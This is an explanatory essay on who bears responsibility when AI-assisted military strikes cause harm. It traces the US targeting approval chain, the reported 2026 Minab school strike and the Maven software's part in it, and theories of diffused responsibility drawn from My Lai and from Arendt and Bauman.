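# Who is responsible when officially approved military AI causes harm

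## How a military strike is approved, and what responsibility means

Armed forces that plan air strikes in advance divide the work among many people. In the United States, intelligence analysts identify a possible target, planners choose a weapon and estimate how many civilians it may kill, military lawyers give advice, a commander approves the attack and a crew carries it out. Since 2017 the Pentagon has been adding software that uses artificial intelligence (AI) to spot possible targets and suggest ways of striking them. The officials and offices that must each agree before forces attack a target form an approval chain. (A comparable chain decides whether a new weapon may enter service at all.)

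The approval chain exists partly to catch mistakes, but it sometimes misses them. People can then die in a strike that officials approved at every step, and no one answers for it. In July 2026, more than four months after a strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, reportedly killed at least 175 people, the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) was still pressing the Defense Department to give Congress its complete investigation. To work out who should answer for such a strike, we need to know how strikes are approved and be clear about what "responsible" means.

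### One strike, step by step

In an invented case, an analyst correctly lists a building on the edge of a town as an ammunition store in a target database in 2019. The soldiers using it leave in 2022, and a baker rents it. When a war begins in 2026, the database entry has not changed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a US manual on targeting, describes the steps that would follow.

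The analyst's work is stored in an electronic target folder, a set of linked pages with the intelligence, planning and legal information about one site. In 2019 the analyst looked at pictures of the building, which perhaps showed sentries at the gate and army trucks in the yard. By 2026 those pictures are seven years old, but unless somebody asks for new ones, nobody later in the chain will get a closer look at the building than the analyst did.

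Other officials then check the entry through vetting and validation. In vetting, intelligence agencies look again at what the site is and what it does. This check is optional, and a commander asks for it when a site carries a high risk of misidentification or may serve both soldiers and civilians. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target because the agencies could not cope, so an unremarkable ammunition store might well go unvetted. The agencies' replies do not bind the commander. The manual describes them as a way to clarify risk, "not to reduce or share in the risk of a strike". Validation applies to every planned target. A board confirms that the site fits the commander's objectives and that attacking it would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the directives that limit when forces may fire. The board's members know the objectives and the rules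 at first hand, but they rely on the folder for the claim that the building holds ammunition.

Under US doctrine, officers must review current intelligence from all sources and may not simply accept an existing database label, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026), a legal analysis of the Minab strike. The military also keeps a continuously updated no-strike list of protected places such as schools and hospitals, but a building that has become one can be added only after someone notices the change.

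Next, planners match a weapon to the building, using computer models that predict how much damage a given bomb will do to a structure of that size, shape and hardness. Trained staff also estimate collateral damage, meaning the harm to civilians and civilian property around the target. They know the weapons' effects from test data, but they rely on the folder for who is inside the building. If the folder wrongly lists the building as an ammunition store, their estimate will cover the neighbours but leave out the baker inside. The estimate can be too low even when the calculation is correct. When expected civilian harm passes a set threshold, the case goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President, so an error that lowers the estimate can also let a lower-ranking person approve the strike.

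A military lawyer, known in the US forces as a judge advocate, advises on whether the attack would be lawful. Three duties matter most: to attack only military objectives, to refrain when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain, and to do everything feasible beforehand to verify the target. The lawyer depends on others for the facts, so a legal review that starts from an outdated label will not reveal that the label is outdated, as Just Security points out about Minab.

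The joint force commander sees less information about the building than anyone earlier in the process. Staff condense the folder into a target brief and add the brief to a plan, which a subordinate commander approves. The joint force commander then normally hears a summary of the plan and approves, rejects or amends a ranked list of targets, where the bakery is one entry among many. The commander's first-hand knowledge is of the campaign, including what it needs, what it can sustain and how much risk to accept. The intelligence agencies should get another chance to raise concerns at this stage, especially if a long time has passed since validation.

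The crew act last, working from a set of coordinates. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the final steps for a planned target "simply confirm, verify, and validate previous decisions", although they can still lead to a change or a cancellation. The crew know whether the bomb went where they sent it. The first assessment after the attack covers much the same thing, the impact and the visible damage, so an accurate hit on the bakery could be mistaken for a success until news arrives from the ground.

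The chain therefore contains many checks, but few of them re-examine the original fact. Most officials add something (a legal opinion, a weapon, a judgement about priorities) and pass that fact along. The error was still avoidable, since any of them could have asked when the building was last photographed. The Pentagon recognises this weakness. In *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, Aftergood (2016) highlighted a warning, printed in bold in a targeting manual, that failing to take due care in developing targets could cause serious strategic damage.

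### Where AI enters the chain

Public argument about AI in war has mostly concerned autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, a definition close to the Red Cross's. A decision-support system proposes, ranks or checks targets while a human formally decides. The two can be hard to tell apart. Holland Michel (2024), in *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies*, imagines a drone that alerts its operators to something of interest and leaves the rest to them. Nobody would call that drone an autonomous weapon, but its status is less clear if it also draws up the plan of attack and the human only accepts or declines.

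The best-documented decision-support system is Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the US military. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes software that gathers satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map. Image-recognition models mark possible targets with a yellow box. The user picks a target and compares the aircraft or other weapons within reach by time, distance and fuel, then orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Human analysts are still meant to review the models' labels.

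In the invented case, the software might put a yellow box around the delivery vans behind the bakery. The analyst would then have to decide whether to disagree with the box, where before they had to decide what the vans were. The work also moves faster. CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times what they could have managed before. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an army targeting team of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell that had more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. Both figures measure output, not how many bad entries a team of 20 would catch.

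Most known cases of AI in targeting involve decision support, in large part because of how strikes are approved. Nearly all the decisions before a strike are about analysis and planning, and people make them at computers. The Pentagon also turned to AI because its drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch. Software that sorts the video fits into the existing approval chain without changing who signs off, whereas the Defense Department requires a separate senior review for certain autonomous weapons. Holland Michel expects military AI to keep playing mostly a supporting part in killing for the foreseeable future. He adds that blame may be harder to apportion when a person and a machine reach a decision together than when a person decides to launch a fully autonomous weapon.

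### Five meanings of "responsible"

Suppose the bomb kills the baker and ten customers. People will ask who was responsible, and they may mean any of five things.

People who ask who is responsible for the harm may mean who caused it. The crew did, by releasing the bomb. So did the 2019 analyst, because the mission would not have happened without that analyst's entry. In a weak sense, so did the landlord who rented out the building. With so many people among the causes, identifying them does little to settle who is responsible.

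On the usual account, a person deserves moral blame only if they had some control over what happened and either knew the risk or should have known it. The crew probably don't deserve blame, because they had good coordinates and could not see inside. A reviewer who noticed the date on the photographs and passed the folder on anyway deserves some.

Criminal guilt is narrower still. A war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge, and Just Security concludes that a mistake arising from an old database entry falls well short of that. The United States has not joined the treaty, though most of its allies have. The more realistic charge for an American reviewer would be dereliction of duty under US military law. A prosecutor would have to show that the reviewer had a duty to check, knew or should have known of it, and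 failed to do it through negligence or on purpose. Just Security reads this offence as covering only uniformed personnel, which would rule out the charge for a civilian reviewer.

A state can be liable, meaning that it owes something to the victims, even when no individual is guilty. If recent pictures of the bakery were easy to get and nobody looked, the state may have broken its duty to verify targets, whatever each official believed. The United States holds that a reasonable, good-faith belief that a target is lawful is enough, so the dispute becomes whether the belief was reasonable. The Hague Convention of 1907 made a warring state responsible for the acts of its armed forces and, where the case called for it, liable to pay compensation. The baker's family could in principle claim compensation even if nobody went to prison.

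Finally, responsibility can mean a duty to explain. A general who approved the strike may have to tell a parliament or a court why, even if the general turns out to have done nothing wrong. This duty begins before anyone has proved a breach, because a credible allegation of a serious breach is enough to oblige a state to investigate.

Responsibility, in the strict sense, belongs to the person or body that others can rightly blame or hold liable for a harm. It includes moral blame, criminal guilt and the liability of states, but not causation alone. Accountability means having to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences. It comes in degrees, and Holland Michel notes two ways it can go wrong even when somebody does face consequences. They may fall on the wrong person, or they may be too light, such as a stern talking-to for a decision that killed several civilians. Writers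 on the subject often confuse these ideas, and the confusion does harm because an official can truthfully deny one and sound as if they had denied them all. For example, an official who says that no crime took place has not answered a family asking for compensation.

### Scattered blame and missing blame

Two ideas from philosophy describe how an approval chain can make responsibility hard to assign, and they are easy to confuse. The first, the problem of many hands, is the difficulty of blaming any one person for an outcome to which many contributed a little. In the bakery case, the analyst never set a date for a second look, the board read quickly, the planner trusted the board, and the lawyer asked about the neighbours but not the building. Each was slightly at fault, but no single lapse seems to deserve the punishment that eleven deaths would call for.

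A responsibility gap is a harm for which it seems someone should answer, though no person meets the conditions for blame. The bakery example would involve such a gap if the 2026 analyst did ask for new pictures, but the software labelled the bakery a depot because of a quirk in its training that no user could detect. Holland Michel explains why it would be unfair to blame people for this kind of error. The users had no means of noticing it, and the engineers, if they tested in good faith, could not have fixed a fault that nobody knew about. The wrong label would lead to a wrong estimate of the building's military value and then to a wrong decision to attack it, and the commander would be no better placed than the analyst to see the error.

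The difference matters in practice. Scattered blame calls for better ways of finding and adding up each person's share, but if nobody is to blame, punishing anyone would mean punishing an innocent person, which does happen. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study of drone swarms in disaster response, warns that blame tends to fall on the operator nearest the system unless the organisation has decided in advance who is responsible for what. It is also not always clear whether blame is scattered or absent. A slower process or a second analyst might have caught an error that "nobody could have noticed", in which case the people who set the pace bear some responsibility.

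### Three explanations

There are three views on why nobody is held to account. One is that official approval itself removes responsibility, because every official can point to the other signatures and rely on the completed paperwork instead of their own judgement. Another is that nobody can fairly be blamed for the machine's errors, because the people around it could neither foresee nor detect them. A third is that commanders remain responsible throughout, but the institutions that could investigate and punish them choose not to.

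These views could all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions, so evidence can distinguish some of them. If approval dissolves responsibility, people who act under orders or share a decision should feel less that the decision was theirs, and should perhaps check less carefully. The argument about machines depends on whether a person reviewing AI advice can catch its errors. If reviewers catch them when they have enough time and a second source, the fault for missed errors moves to whoever took those away.

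Older cases matter as much, because if officials usually escaped punishment for mistaken strikes planned without AI, then AI can hardly be the main reason they escape it now. Holland Michel suspects this is so, and calls it a faulty assumption that AI will disrupt a system of accountability that currently works. Views also differ on what the records do. An approval chain leaves a trail of names, dates and signatures that could lead an investigator to the person who passed the old photograph, but only if the investigator is allowed to read it and someone is willing to act on what it contains.

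## The 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran

On 28 February 2026, the first morning of the US and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, a town near the Strait of Hormuz. The case resembles the baker's, except that someone had noticed and recorded the change years before the strike.

The Pentagon has not published its findings. Satellite images, video and lists of the dead establish most of what happened at the school, but not why it was a target. Nearly all the evidence on that question comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

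### The morning of the strike

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. The school taught boys on the ground floor and girls upstairs, according to Airwars (2026), a London group that documents civilian deaths in war, though the press usually calls it a girls' school. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* that some pupils were the children of Guard officers and others came from local families.

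Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m. When the news reached Minab, school staff started calling parents to collect their children. One father picked up his ten-year-old son and left, then heard the explosions ten minutes later. Many other parents were still on their way.

The exact time of the strike is uncertain. Just Security puts it between about 10:00 and 10:45, but witness accounts collected by Airwars place it later. An injured teacher remembered the first missile at about 11:16, and one mother said the school had phoned her at 11:08. Accounts also differ on whether two or three missiles hit the school. After the first, the principal moved pupils into a prayer room, and the next missile hit that room.

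The missiles were almost certainly American. The investigative group Bellingcat located a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the Guard base, with smoke already rising near the school, and the United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. The video does not show the school being hit. Iran's state broadcaster published photographs of missile fragments that looked like parts of a Tomahawk, but CNN, in *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, could not confirm where they had come from. The strongest evidence is from the US military. On 5 March Reuters reported that the military's own investigators thought US forces were probably responsible. The closest the government has come to a formal admission is a later statement by Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters running the war, that the attack on the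 school "correlated" with US strikes on the base.

### How many people died

In April, the Minab prosecutor announced a final count of 156 dead, replacing an earlier Iranian figure of 168. The new count consists of 120 pupils (73 boys and 47 girls), 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician from the clinic next door and an unborn child. Airwars made its own count from public sources and identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or under. Its upper limit is 168.

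Other totals are higher. A representative of Iran's teachers' unions told TIME (2026) that about 175 people had died, at least 108 of them children. Iranian officials have put the toll at more than 175, the number most often repeated in Washington. Cohen's July report for CNN, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites Iranian state media for 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 in total. Most outlets give 168 as the state media's total for children and adults combined, so the 182 figure may come from a misunderstanding.

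The explosions left many bodies unrecognisable, and some families had to wait for DNA tests, which helps explain why early counts varied. The Airwars minimum almost matches the prosecutor's figure and is the easiest count to check, because Airwars names each person included.

### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building once belonged to the base. Satellite images show a single compound in 2013, and a fence and separate entrance for the school in 2016, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), citing CNN. Bloomberg found that the walls were finished by 2017 and described a 2018 image showing brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, as Erfan (2026) recounts in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. An analyst could have seen the change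 using public sources. Reuters, in *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, also found a public website with dozens of photographs of the pupils, and a local business listing.

Cooper, however, told Congress in May that the school was on an active cruise missile base, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported for Reuters in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. The AP also judged that the school was inside the base's outer wall, though behind its own fence. Whichever description is right, the missiles hit a working school that the target database still listed as part of a military site.

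In 2019 an analyst noted that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school, according to a letter that 25 Democratic senators sent in July (U.S. Senate, 2026). The note went into a digital tool that was not linked to the official database staff use to develop targets. Others reviewed the site several more times in later years, but nobody updated the database. The senators took these details from press reports, so their letter is not independent confirmation. However, a US official gave the AP a similar account and added that the staff who developed the target did not know the building was a school.

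Senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote in a letter that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". Because validators take their facts from the target folder, each round of validation could pass on the same error.

The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. Its automated replacement is years late, and at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to it. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in the system.

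CNN reported the most serious allegation in early July. Its sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform displayed warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed them. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. If the report is right, the commanders who approved the strikes knew that some of their information was old. The published accounts do not establish whether any of them saw a warning about this particular building or only knew that many entries were stale. A commander who overrode a specific warning would be much more clearly at fault. The senators also doubted the need to hurry, since the administration had spent weeks planning the war.

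Other checks might still have caught the error. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it asked intelligence agencies for vetting, an optional second review. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting would be unthinkable for strikes on the first day of a campaign. Wes Bryant, who had worked in the Pentagon's civilian-protection office, said the no-strike list of protected sites was out of date and that this was common knowledge in the Pentagon. Bloomberg's sources said that no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site, after deep cuts to the staff who did such work.

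Early reports differed on what the planners thought they were hitting. One person told The Washington Post (2026) that the building was on the target list as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. According to most later reports, the planners thought they were hitting a naval facility. The published report would presumably resolve this, because the target folder should record the building's label and the evidence for it.

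### What Maven did

In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a status meant to secure long-term funding. Maven is Palantir's software for marking and reviewing possible targets. It supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary that cites Reuters. Maven included Anthropic's language model Claude, and The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

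The first day's strikes hit more than 1,000 targets, or about one every minute and a half. Planners had chosen many of these beforehand, so the rate does not mean that someone spent 90 seconds on each. Staff still had far less time to finalise targets than in earlier wars. Bloomberg reported that Maven cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes.

It is harder to say what Maven contributed to this error. According to Bloomberg, Pentagon investigators listed overreliance on AI as one cause, along with flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staff cuts. Some CENTCOM personnel had reportedly expected Maven to flag the old and inconsistent information about Minab, but it did not. None of these accounts describes Maven misreading a picture of the school.

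Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. The Pentagon says that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself, and that human commanders make the decisions. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the software, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

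Everyone accepts that the data were wrong, but they disagree about whose job it was to notice. If CENTCOM staff assumed that the software checked for outdated information, while Palantir assumed that the military did, the check could have been missed without anyone deciding to skip it. Maven may also have played almost no part in choosing the school, which had been in the target database for years. In March, more than 100 House Democrats asked Hegseth whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a human had verified it. They have received no public answer.

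After the strike, CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, another summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. It still cannot correct the official database. The changes suggest that an automated check of this kind was feasible, which makes it harder to argue that nobody could have caught the error. They do not prove that Palantir was at fault, because a company may improve a product after an accident it did not cause.

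Public evidence about Maven's accuracy in war is thin. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that Maven has reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, as its supporters say it has. That leaves open whether Maven made targeting worse, since deaths can also rise because forces strike more targets or commanders accept more risk to civilians.

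### The inquiry and the missing report

President Trump has given several accounts of the strike. On 7 March he told reporters, without offering evidence, that Iran had done it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, standing next to him, said the matter was under investigation, ProPublica reported. A few days later Trump said he did not know enough and would accept the inquiry's results (Ali and Stewart, 2026, *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data*). In June he said both that "mistakes are made" and "I don't think it was us". In July he conceded that old intelligence or a US mistake might have been the cause, but suggested that images of the missile fragments could be "AI generated".

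The military reached an answer much sooner. After a strike, it carries out a battle damage assessment in up to three stages. Three sources told Cohen that staff finished the first two within a week and found the United States responsible. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Nobody had ordered that stage by early July. The sources said such a review almost always follows a noteworthy strike, and called its absence unprecedented.

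A US official gave Cohen an innocent explanation, saying that a separate, independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not run together. This is partly reasonable, because the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied the outdated data and would have been examining its own work in a third-stage review. Another of Cohen's sources said that both could have gone ahead at once, and thought the Pentagon was in "damage control". In 2025 a third-stage review had contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and Hegseth later fired the agency's director. That is a plausible motive, but so far only one unnamed source has suggested it.

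A general from outside CENTCOM, whom the Pentagon has not named, led the independent investigation and submitted a report in April, which CENTCOM has held since. CENTCOM also restricted access to the interviews with service members to a handful of officers, so commanders still ordering strikes on Iran could not easily learn from them. The official who defended the delay said the failures went back years, involved many layers and needed more study. Yet after a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Defense Department accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

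Cooper told Congress in May that the inquiry was complex but nearly complete, and promised to be transparent about it. In June congressional officials told NBC News that they feared the administration would classify the results, as Kube and Tsirkin reported in *Investigation into Strike on Iran Girls' School May Never Be Released*. The 25 senators then gave the Pentagon a week to finish the investigation and hand it over in full, with an unclassified version for the public and a plan to prevent another such strike. The Pentagon answered that the investigation was ongoing. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator on the Armed Services Committee, also complained, telling the AP that Congress had not received enough information and that he expected a full report.

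In his letter of 24 July, Kaine asked how an analyst can raise a concern about a target, what happens after one does, and who else had to sign off on the Minab report. The last question matters because any official in the report's own approval chain can ask for more work, and the resulting delay may never be any one person's responsibility.

In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and the State Department dismissed its report as not credible. In October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the Pentagon's report until at least after the 3 November midterm elections, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The Pentagon's report had been nearly finished for months. By early December there was still no news of its release or of any disciplinary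 action.

### What each link knew and approved

The table follows the chain from the first note to the launch. Palantir has made its defence in public, but most of the others are arguments that the people involved could plausibly make.

| Link in the chain | What they reportedly knew | What they did or approved | What they could say in their defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst in 2019 | The site seemed to have become a school | Recorded the change | "I wrote it down. Linking the databases was not my job." |
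| Later reviewers | The old label; perhaps not the 2019 note | Kept the site as a valid target | The correction was in a tool with no link to the target database |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | The database had long-standing deficiencies | Supplied the outdated data | Its analysts could not update every entry before the war |
| CENTCOM target developers | The official entry, but not that the building was a school | Produced the coordinates | They used the official data and had little time |
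| Palantir | Not established | Supplied Maven; approved no strike | Checking the underlying data was not its responsibility |
| Civilian-harm staff | Nothing about the site, which they did not review | Nothing | Few of them were left, and nobody brought them the case |
| Military lawyers | Not established; normally the target folder | Normally, advice on whether a strike is lawful | They depend on others for the facts |
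| Senior commanders | Some intelligence was badly out of date, according to Cohen | Approved the strikes | Others had validated the site, and perhaps no warning named this building |
| Missile crews | The coordinates | Launched the missiles | They could not see the building or recheck the intelligence |
| Hegseth and Trump | No public evidence that they knew of the site | The war and its opening assault | They left individual targets to commanders |

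## The view that official approval itself dissolves responsibility

Most of the defences in that table are that someone else signed off or that the decision was another office's job. On the view that approval dissolves responsibility, these are more than convenient excuses. Even officials who are neither cruel nor dishonest may stop seeing a killing as something they have to decide about, because an authority has allowed it and their own part in the approval chain is small and familiar.

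Supporters of this view do not always say how strong a claim they are making. They may mean that officials feel less responsible, that outsiders cannot work out how much blame each official deserves, or that there is less blame in total. Someone could accept the first claim and still reject the last.

### Three processes that weaken moral restraint

The social psychologist Herbert Kelman and the sociologist Lee Hamilton worked out the fullest version of this view. In "The My Lai Massacre", the first chapter of their book *Crimes of Obedience* (1989), they asked why ordinary people take part in mass killings of civilians who pose no threat. They identified authorization, routinization and dehumanization as conditions that weaken the usual restraints. They found no evidence that most participants were sadists, and doubted that hatred of the victims triggered the killing.

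Authorization happens when a legitimate authority orders violence, encourages it or lets it pass. The person obeying then thinks about the duty to obey instead of whether the act is right. In Kelman and Hamilton's words, "the individual is absolved of the responsibility to make personal moral choices", though they are describing how it looks to that person and do not excuse anyone. If superiors never punish a certain kind of killing, subordinates may conclude that it is allowed, even without an explicit order.

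People who have agreed to take part may still have second thoughts. Routinization makes this less likely by turning the work into small, regular steps and dividing it among offices. People then make fewer decisions, so there are fewer occasions for moral questions to come up, and each person concentrates on doing their own step well. The offices also reassure one another, because someone who receives a file in the usual format with the usual initials takes it as a sign that everything is in order. Kelman and Hamilton thought routinization worked best on people far from the victims, at desks or in bomber cockpits.

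Dehumanization removes the hesitation that might come from thinking about the victims. Kelman and Hamilton argued that we see people as fully human when we grant them identity, as individuals with their own lives to lead, and community, as members of a network of people who care for each other. Someone who sees victims only as a category, such as "Viet Cong", or as a number in a body count grants them neither.

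### My Lai

Kelman and Hamilton's main case is the massacre that US soldiers committed on 16 March 1968 in Son My, a South Vietnamese village that included the hamlet Americans called My Lai 4. An Army inquiry under Lieutenant General William Peers found that they killed at least 175 people, and possibly more than 400 (findings reproduced in the online archive Famous Trials).

It is still unclear who, if anyone, ordered the killing of civilians. Lieutenant Colonel Frank Barker planned the operation as an attack on an enemy battalion, apparently without written orders. Officers at the briefings heard that all civilians would have left for market by 7 a.m., and Barker did not say what to do with any who stayed. Captain Ernest Medina then briefed his company at the end of a funeral for a sergeant killed by a booby trap. Some of his men thought he had told them to kill everyone. Peers concluded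 that commanders at each level had embellished the order and the intelligence before passing them down, until the soldiers expected an armed camp with hardly any civilians.

They found old men, women and children, and nobody fought back. Lieutenant William Calley told Private Paul Meadlo, who was guarding a group of villagers, "you know what to do with" them. Meadlo went on guarding them. When Calley returned, he asked why they were not dead and began shooting. Meadlo joined in, crying as he fired.

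The news also changed as it went up the chain of command. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot who had watched from above, complained through his own superiors that soldiers had committed serious war crimes. Officers at each level played the complaint down before it reached the division's commander, Major General Samuel Koster. Koster had the brigade commander, Colonel Oran Henderson, investigate, and accepted a report that Peers called the product of "little more than a pretense". Medina told his men not to talk about the day, according to the inquiry's findings on him, also at Famous Trials. Army directives required soldiers to report war crimes to their commanding officer, but were unclear about what to do if that officer had taken part. Peers noted that some men had met their minimum duty by reporting what they knew to their commander. He thought the truth would probably have come out promptly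 if they had gone further. It came out a year later because Ronald Ridenhour, a soldier who had not been there, wrote to 30 officials and politicians.

Peers named 28 officers, two of them generals, and two enlisted men for failing to report the killings, suppressing information or other lapses. Four of the officers had already died. According to a 1974 New York Times count that a National History Day website quotes, the Army accused 14 officers of covering up the massacre, then dropped the case against 13, and a court-martial acquitted the other, Henderson. Time's *Armed Forces* reported that Koster lost one of his two stars and that he and his deputy received letters of censure. Another court-martial acquitted Medina. Calley was the only person convicted for the massacre. A jury of combat veterans found him guilty of murdering at least 22 people. He received a life sentence, which the authorities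 later cut to ten years, and served about three, under house arrest in his apartment.

Kelman and Hamilton suspected that prosecutors concentrated on Calley for a practical reason. Much of the killing happened in confusion, and nobody could establish who had shot whom, but Calley had executed stationary victims in front of witnesses. Prosecutors therefore pursued the man who stood closest to the victims and had seen exactly who they were. After a mistaken air strike, a prosecutor looking for Calley's equivalent might find a crew member who had only a set of coordinates.

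My Lai also shows the limits of authorization. Private James Dursi stood beside Meadlo and refused to fire. Hugh Thompson landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers, and told his crew to shoot the Americans if they opened fire. Thompson ranked below Calley but was outside his line of command, which may have made defiance easier. Calley testified that no one had ever told him he had a choice about orders. The judge, Colonel Reid Kennedy, instructed the jury that a soldier is "a reasoning agent", and that an unlawful order excuses him only if he did not know it was unlawful and a person of ordinary sense would not have known either. That test clearly does not excuse a soldier who shoots captive children on orders, but it usually excuses one who is ordered to fire a missile at an approved target, even if the target turns out to be a school. The legal rule that convicted Calley is therefore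 little help in assigning responsibility for mistakes.

### What Americans said they would do

A few weeks after Calley's trial, Kelman and Hamilton surveyed 990 American adults. According to Isenman's (1990) review of their book, *Crimes of Obedience*, most disapproved of the trial, and "fully half" said they would have followed orders to shoot in a situation like My Lai.

*The Social Psychology of Authority* (Tyler, 1990), another review of the book, describes the reasons people gave. Those who would have fired, and expected others to do the same, thought soldiers under orders are not individually responsible. Of those who would have refused, some expected most others to refuse too, because they thought nothing could justify killing civilians. Others thought most people would shoot, and attributed their own refusal to personal revulsion. More educated respondents were less likely to say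 they would obey.

In a second survey, in 1976, most people approved of the trial and said they would refuse to shoot. Isenman takes this as a shift in public opinion. However, the second survey covered only the Boston area, so part of the difference may come from who was asked. Both surveys also measured what people predicted about themselves, which is a poor guide to what they would do under fire. (Laboratory experiments on obedience test behaviour more directly.)

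Tyler's more basic objection was that Kelman and Hamilton mostly portray reluctant people who set their own morals aside, while some of the officers at My Lai seem to have been ambitious. Their instructions were vague, their superiors wanted aggression, and they may have been eager to supply it. If so, they still judged for themselves, and official approval gave them an excuse afterwards. Tyler also thought the book had too little on the educated leaders who designed the policies. It is similarly doubtful that approval suspended the judgment of the commanders who reportedly bypassed warnings of outdated intelligence before the Iran war, since overriding a warning for speed is a choice.

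### Rule by nobody

The political theorist Hannah Arendt made a similar case about large organisations in general. In *On Violence* (1970), she called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody", a system of offices so intricate that no person or group can be held responsible. She considered it the most tyrannical kind of rule because citizens have no one to ask for an explanation. At My Lai, a villager's relative who asked who had ordered the killing would have heard a different answer at every level.

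In *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989), the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman drew on Kelman's three processes to argue that a fine division of labour replaces moral responsibility with technical responsibility. Workers ask whether they have done the task properly and leave its purpose to others. Bauman's example is a factory that makes napalm, an incendiary used in Vietnam. Its workers would not think of themselves as burning children, because each handles only one step of a process that ends far away. Likewise, a targeting planner can take pride in choosing the smallest bomb that will destroy a building and never ask whether that building is still a depot.

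Dennis Thompson, another political theorist, named the problem of many hands in a 1980 article on public officials. When many officials contribute to a decision, he wanted to judge each by what that person contributed, knew and could have done, rather than blame whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole. Arendt took a similar line on Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to Nazi death camps. She wrote that he may have been a cog, but that a court turns cogs back into human beings. Both thinkers therefore support the claim that organisations hide who is responsible, but not the claim that they remove responsibility.

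### Autonomous weapons as a new authority

Renic and Schwarz argue in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023) that autonomous weapons intensify all three of Kelman's processes. They say that many of the worst killings in history were calm and systematic, and that machines could make this kind of killing easier. They are answering a common defence of autonomous weapons, that machines do not panic, hate or take revenge. My Lai gives that defence some support, since many of Medina's men wanted revenge.

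They do not equate autonomous weapons with genocide, and most of their examples of harm done without such weapons are less extreme. In Vietnam, the US military measured success by body count, which rewarded soldiers for treating any dead villager as an enemy. In the drone campaigns after 2001, an intelligence source said that the person under surveillance became "just a 'selector' to an analyst", and President Obama later complained that "the machinery of it started becoming too easy".

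Renic and Schwarz argue that the machine itself becomes a source of authorization. Operators rarely understand how it reached a result, and neither do their commanders, so both can do little except trust it. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, Güneysu expects operators to follow the machine as they would a seasoned veteran and to feel less responsible for the outcome.

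Routinization increases because programmers, trainers and people who set parameters join the chain, each with a technical task. Renic and Schwarz add that doubt is useful because a person who cannot tell whether someone is a fighter has a reason to stop and think. A weapon that turns the same uncertainty into a score, and fires above a threshold, removes that pause. Dehumanization then affects both the target, whom the software represents as a pattern in an array of numbers, and the operator, who has seconds to react and becomes little more than another component.

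The philosopher Deane Baker and the lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, whom Renic and Schwarz cite as opponents, answer that the weapon only carries out rules people gave it, so those people remain responsible. Renic and Schwarz think this is true but incomplete, because engineers train such systems on data and cannot specify in advance how the systems will classify everything they encounter. This is a good reply about prediction but a weaker one about blame, because a commander who releases a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict has still decided to take that risk.

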